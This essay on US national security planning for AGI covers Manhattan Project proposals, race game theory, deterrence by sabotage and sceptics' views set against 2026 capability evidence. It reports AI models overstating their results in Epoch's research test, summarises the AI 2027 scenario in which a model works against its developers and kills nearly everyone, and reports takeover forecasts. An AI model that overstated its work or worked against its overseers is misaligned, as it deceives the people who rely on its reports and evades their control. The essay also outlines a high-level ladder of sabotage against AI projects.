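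The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding to match, so that it could sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies without returning to Congress each year. It also asked that the Secretary of Defense give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. The recommendation did not name a sum.

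The evidence was thin for a proposal this large. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's statement that the two countries were "neck and neck", but that statement covers critical and emerging technologies in general. The Commission also listed AI with chips, aviation, batteries and robotics among the industries China wants to dominate globally. Neither point shows that China had a crash programme for AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that, historically, countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That is true of some technologies, but it does not show that AGI is one of them or that a government project would develop it first.

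The case for public money has weakened since. If companies already spend on AI infrastructure at the scale of the defence budget, Congress would mostly be paying for what investors are funding anyway. A government project could still add control and security.

RAND's analysts have pointed out that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew what they were building. They had a theory of how a bomb would work, they could calculate how much uranium or plutonium they needed, and it would be obvious whether a test had succeeded. An AGI project would have no agreed test for AGI and no theory that predicts which training run will produce it. Officials could spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still disagree about whether they had built it.

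Security is the best argument for a central project, but centralizing also creates security risks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. But the government can help guard a private laboratory without taking it over. Gathering the work in one place would also give spies and saboteurs a single target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built from today's supply chain could have Chinese backdoors in its data centres. Moving the supply chain to the United States would take years, which would weaken the case for a project justified by speed.

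The safety argument is just as divided. A government that has promised to beat China would be under pressure to ignore bad test results, as companies are, and it would have no domestic competitor to make its safety record look bad by comparison. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the project should exist but sets out what it would need: risk thresholds that halt development, a protected channel for dissenting staff, and a board of technical experts empowered by Congress to block new training runs. She also suggests an emergency reporting system modelled on CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

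This part of the work could start now with few resources. If Aschenbrenner is right that Washington will do nothing for years and then do everything in a few weeks, as it did with COVID-19, officials would do better to write the rules for a project beforehand. Even an official who hopes such a project never happens could still want to have the plan ready.

### *AI 2027* and the decision to race

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which government control could grow without anyone first deciding on a Manhattan Project. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals the weights of its best model early in 2027. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team and approves cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but China has already cut its main data centre off from outside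 networks, so the attacks do little damage.

Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them, and somebody leaks this to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials must choose between pausing the model and keeping the lead over China. In one ending, the committee races on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down, pools the American companies' computing power and builds a model it can control.

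The scenario is fiction, and its writers say they were trying to predict, not recommend. It is useful to a planner mainly because, in it, a handful of people must make the hardest decision within a few weeks, with ambiguous technical evidence and a rival only a few months behind. By then, they have no time to set up an institution that can judge the evidence.

The writers have moved their dates in both directions. In 2025 they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians (the dates by which they put the odds at even) were somewhat later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Extrapolating from that pace alone would put the move from automated coding to superintelligence somewhere between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised the figure to about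 75 per cent in July.

Their other forecasts were also moving earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

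On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Such a system would be well past most definitions of AGI.

They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and at the bottom of that range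 the same calculation gives a speed-up due to AI of only about 1.2-fold. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and said their modelling might contain errors.

Others' views have shifted in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, though he notes that many people remain sceptical.

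An agency should take these forecasts seriously, but they are unstable. Less than three months before the November revision, a speed-up this large had less than a 4 per cent chance under the group's most aggressive model. Forecasts that change this quickly are a good reason to pay for monitoring, but a poor basis for a building programme that takes years and cannot easily change course.

### When does racing pay?

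Researchers at RAND have also studied the US-China race with game theory, which analyses choices that depend on what others will do. An example with invented numbers shows why forecasts of when AGI will arrive are not enough to decide whether to race.

Suppose two countries can each race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth −100, and the status quo is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race may also end in a loss of control, which is worth −900 to each country. The table gives the average result for one country.

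| Chance that a race ends in disaster | What the rival does | Result of racing | Result of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Holds back | 50 | 0 |
| 5% | Races | −45 | −140 |
| 20% | Holds back | −100 | 0 |
| 20% | Races | −180 | −260 |

When the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and end up at −45 though both would have preferred that neither did. The incentives change at 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, a country should race only if its rival does, so two countries that could verify each other's restraint would both stop.

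Leaders who believe the first version will want a Manhattan Project, while those who believe the second will want inspectors. They disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how much winning is worth, which has little to do with whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2032. The value of winning is especially doubtful. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A first strike would have to destroy nearly every enemy weapon on the first try, with no realistic test beforehand, against an opponent who can use decoys and move its forces. If he is right, 100 is far too high a value for winning, and coming second would be bad but survivable.

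### Deterrence by sabotage

A third choice is to stop the rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rejected a Manhattan Project because they thought China would try to stop it rather than wait for the United States to gain control of superintelligence or lose control of it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They wrote that a giant desert compound would be easy to see by satellite and to attack, and that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

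They argued that the same vulnerability could keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible actions:

1. Espionage. Spies read a laboratory's messages and documents to find out what it is building.
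2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with training data, weights or chips, so that the finished model disappoints and nobody is sure why.
3. Open cyberattacks. Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or their power plants, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

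In the toy example, sabotage changes the first row of the table, where racing against a rival who holds back is worth 50. If the owner of a wrecked project loses 50, racing stops being worthwhile once the rival's sabotage is more likely than not to work. This deterrent doesn't require a treaty, and it might even make both sides safer, since fewer projects would reach the stage at which people could lose control of them.

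This works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that they can, writing that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies and that large data centres are visible from space. But a satellite cannot show how much of a company's research its AI is doing. METR could only place Anthropic's acceleration from AI between a factor of 1.3 and 3, and the estimate astonished forecasters who follow the company closely. A spy with the company's internal files might produce a better estimate, but would still have to persuade a president that it justified an attack.

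Deterrence by sabotage also requires that data centres remain vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They suggest that governments agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects become very hard to hack or infiltrate, rivals lose their less escalatory options, deterrence depends entirely on the threat of missiles, and the standoff becomes dangerously unstable. Better cybersecurity, which nearly everyone recommends as a no-regrets measure, would increase this risk.

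Destroying a data centre might not stop a rival's AGI project, because the rival can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues use Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a model for covert sabotage, but the worm delayed the Iranian programme without ending it.

The hardest part of a policy of sabotaging rivals is setting red lines. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all of the research on their successors with no people involved. They distinguish this from research that people do with AI's help, but a company moves from one to the other a few tasks at a time, and may never do anything on a particular day that looks like an attempt to take over the world. The same chips also run ordinary consumer services. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues'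 collection, think traditional arms control fails for a similar reason. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors might eventually check a site without revealing its secrets. They admit the second idea is speculative.

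Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so a victim may blame a failure on bad luck. But a country that blames bad luck has not learned to fear its rival and will start the run again. Deterrence requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack, which means each must reveal something about how it would do so. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that defenders face a related problem, because threats of retaliation are unlikely to deter sabotage if nobody can prove who did it.

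Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM describes the position the great powers are already in, and they want to make it more stable by moving data centres away from cities and agreeing on what each step of the ladder means. But MAIM is also a recommendation, since they want states to get better at crippling AI projects with cyberattacks. It is also not clear that the great powers are in this position. Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent the early 1960s, when American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did not do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Leaders may well decide to wait, because MAIM requires them to strike a nuclear power first, over a danger that may still be months or years away, whereas nuclear deterrence requires them to retaliate after an attack.

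Still, Mueller shares Mitre's worry about instability: Chinese officials might attack an American laboratory to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage that, if Fearon is right, does not exist. American agencies therefore have reason to prepare for sabotage of American laboratories, whether or not they intend to sabotage anyone else's. Mueller's options for averting an attack are to harden and hide AI facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival so that it sees less need to strike. The new US-China channel for AI incidents could help with reassurance and with working out whether an attack caused a failed training run.

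Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has called for agencies to assess what intelligence would justify acting against a rival's project. The agencies could do this without building new cyberweapons. They would have to write down what evidence they would expect to see if China were close to superintelligence, how confident they would need to be before recommending each step of the ladder, and how they would tell a real breakthrough from a boast. The players in RAND's Two Moonshots game did not have these answers.

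## Why do skeptics call this planning premature, and does the evidence support them?

Many scholars and analysts think the debate over AGI projects and sabotage starts from a mistake. Some believe AGI is decades away, if it is possible at all. Others would object even if it were close, because they find AGI too vague to plan around, think the race to build it distracts from adopting AI, or suspect that people who profit from AI have exaggerated the threat.

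### Is AGI too far off to plan for?

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He uses "AGI" to mean a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, and he still expects AI to keep beating people at many specific tasks. His doubts are more philosophical than technical. He argues that judgement in war depends on values and commitments that machines lack, and quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's line that computers "don't give a damn".

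This argument is hard to refute with test results, because no benchmark measures whether a system cares about anything. But even if the argument is right, most of the security case for planning still holds. A model can break into a power company's network without caring about the outcome, and it could be dangerous long before it outperformed people at everything.

Kannegieter's 2024 objections to AGI by 2027 are easier to check. He argued that language models could not reason through unfamiliar problems, and cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. He also thought that developers might run out of good training data, and that a research agent that even occasionally invented facts would build on its own errors.

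He was too pessimistic about reasoning and data. Developers partly got around both problems with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. This works especially well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Unreliability has been harder to fix.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing people on a large set of tasks and giving the same tasks to AI models. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. On 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27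 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's numbers in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

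*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI models had about as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth less impressive, but the best models were already past that easier range by March 2025.

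Even METR's staff have found the numbers hard to interpret. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours. By March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, she had called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). That model's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

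The time horizon is limited evidence about AGI because its tasks are mostly software work with checkable answers. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and a prominent sceptic, welcomed the new tasks and said the poor results did not surprise him. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

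OpenAI's "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of their real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. A success rate just under half on the two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a time horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

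The gap is much wider when a model must succeed 80 per cent of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, starts from an extrapolation of METR's chart in which September's best models could do 26.7-hour tasks at that success rate. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's real figure and 177 times Google's, so the real figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, since METR did not measure the 26.7 hours and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Anthropic, which may be ahead, has not published comparable data. Still, an intelligence agency's work is probably more like OpenAI's messy internal tasks than a benchmark.

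In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (2026), the research group Epoch AI described asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, which is close to what Kannegieter feared. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The test covered one invention, so it cannot show how often models would fail at others.

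The best evidence against the skeptics is METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. METR also observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers.

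METR's estimate and Epoch's test are compatible, because models could speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the best ideas. AGI's arrival before 2030 may depend largely on whether models learn to supply those ideas too, and none of these results shows whether they will.

### How forecasters have responded

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for RAND in April 2026 (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*) and found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in the 2022 survey. These answers don't account for progress since 2023.

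Sarma and colleagues gave some weight to several methods having moved in the same direction. But they warned that the methods were immature and that too few forecasts had resolved to show which methods to trust. AI models drafted most of the review's text, though the researchers directed the work and checked the citations.

When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027 in November, they supported it with several calculations that put a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. These calculations are not fully independent, because several use Anthropic's data or METR's assessment of Anthropic, and an error in those sources would affect more than one calculation. In August, the same group had conceded that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

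The defence press has noticed the November revisions. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, told Defense One's readers that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year, according to experts. But the forecasters behind the revisions mostly took AGI seriously already. Kapoor has restated his doubts, and there is no sign that Lindsay has changed his mind. Even Mowshowitz, who is very worried about superintelligence, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and he warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year.

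People who thought in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was very unlikely should probably raise their estimates now. Lindsay's near-zero estimate is hard to defend under the broader definition of AGI that most planners use, but there is still plenty of evidence for expecting AGI to arrive after 2030.

### Can agencies wait until the evidence is clearer?

A skeptic could reasonably tell agencies to wait a year or two and see. Whether they have time to wait depends on how long they need to prepare, and AI can change a lot in the time a large department takes to write its first report.

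Section 1535 allows about 13.4 months between the day the law took effect and the Pentagon committee's report to Congress. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about 13-fold before Congress received the report. When the law passed, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. By November 2026 it was 27 hours, which suggests a doubling time of about 4.5 months, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was closer to seven months.

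| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 13.4 months | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 13-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 4.5 months | 8-fold | 1,600-fold |
| 7 months | 4-fold | 120-fold |

The last column deserves little trust. Multiplying 27 hours by 10,000 gives a task that would take one person about 135 years, which METR has no way to time. The calculation assumes a constant rate, but growth could slow if developers run short of chips or money, or speed up if AI does more of the research. It also covers mostly software tasks at a 50 per cent success rate, and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can handle.

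Even at the slowest rate, though, the models a committee first studies will be badly out of date by the time it reports. That is a reason to start early, but it also partly supports the skeptics, because a detailed plan written around today's models would soon be obsolete. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance, meaning observable events that would make an agency revisit its assumptions. They also think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s.

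One of their suggested triggers is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Two working weeks is 80 hours, about three times METR's top figure, so at the rates above models could complete projects of that length with 50 per cent reliability between May and October 2027. Another trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46 per cent is a success rate on tasks of one length that staff chose to hand over, so it is weak evidence of how much of all AI research is automated.

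### Is AGI too vague to plan around?

Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a fellow computer scientist, object to the argument about dates because they don't consider AGI a clear or actionable threshold. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them calling it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone. They argue that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads through society over a long period. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls AGI an "arbitrary term" and praises Trump's AI Action Plan for leaving it out.

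An official who asks when AGI will arrive could get answers 69 years apart, depending on the definition. In the survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires people to put the machines to work.

This objection greatly weakens the case for a national programme to reach AGI first. It matters less for hedged planning, which can be based on specific AI abilities, as Sarma and colleagues' triggers are. Narayanan gave Sarma and colleagues feedback, as did Mitre, Predd and Kokotajlo, so the two camps are at least reading each other's work.

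The Pentagon's committee has no legal definition of AGI to work from. It could help by replacing the single threshold with a list of the abilities that would worry commanders.

### Does the race for AGI get in the way of adoption?

In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the United States could build the world's most advanced models and still fall behind countries that make better use of AI. They compare AI to electricity. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes didn't have power outlets until many years later, and no country captured all the benefits. Likewise, a German engineer invented the modern combustion engine, but the American company Ford first dominated the car market because it was better at production.

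Horowitz and Kahn think China understands this better. Its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread adoption across industries by 2027, and the government wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. They cite industry surveys in which 88 per cent of AI pilot projects in the United States never reach production. They recommend AI training for government employees, better data systems, and billions of dollars for procurement, especially at the Pentagon.

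Eric Schmidt, who helped write the MAIM proposal in March 2025, made a similar argument later that year. He and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that people should stop obsessing over AGI, as Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes. Someone can consistently fear a rival's superintelligence and think Americans talk about it too much, but Schmidt's emphasis clearly changed.

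Horowitz and Kahn mainly criticize the rush to build AGI. They explicitly want officials to keep thinking about it, and they note that China is investing in it too. Horowitz also co-edited a RAND series on the AGI race, and Mitre drew on his work in the Senate testimony. The two sides are closer on hedged planning than the essay's title suggests.

Planning for AGI has probably not taken much away from adoption so far, since the Pentagon's committee has no budget or staff of its own and Hegseth's strategy puts adoption first. It would hinder adoption much more if it took up the few people who understand AI well, as in the hedging example. A Manhattan Project for AGI would compete with adoption for engineers, chips and electricity on a far larger scale. Much of what Horowitz and Kahn recommend would also help agencies prepare for AGI, because staff who already use AI every day will understand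 a sudden advance sooner.

The comparison with electricity is weaker in two cases that matter a lot for security. Hackers can use a new model the day they get it, without retraining a workforce or rewriting procurement rules, while the organisations they attack may take years to adopt better defences. AI companies can also use their own models for AI research immediately. If that research speeds up enough, a few laboratories could build much more capable models long before the wider economy has finished adopting today's.

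### Who gains from the alarm?

Lindsay suspects that much of the talk about AGI is self-serving. AI companies attract investment by promising it, and safety rules that they can afford to follow may keep out smaller competitors. Defence contractors and procurement offices can justify expensive weapons by warning that China or Russia might win the race. Lindsay compares this to cybersecurity, where people exaggerated the threat of catastrophic attacks and paid less attention to everyday espionage. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise argues that the promise of imminent AGI biases debates about AI's effects on society.

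Kannegieter is more worried about what officials might do if they believe the story. Leaders who think a contest is existential and will end within a few years can justify almost anything. His example is the domino theory, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam out of fear that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours.

These incentives are real, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

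Todd has a stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His scoring also covers progress in AI, which is weak evidence of whether AI will win wars or overturn nuclear deterrence. Exaggerated claims about those military effects are harder to catch because they have no 18-month record to check, and contractors have the most to gain from them. Companies also make money from the adoption that sceptics recommend. Horowitz and Kahn note that OpenAI and Anthropic were letting the government use their models almost free, "at least for now".
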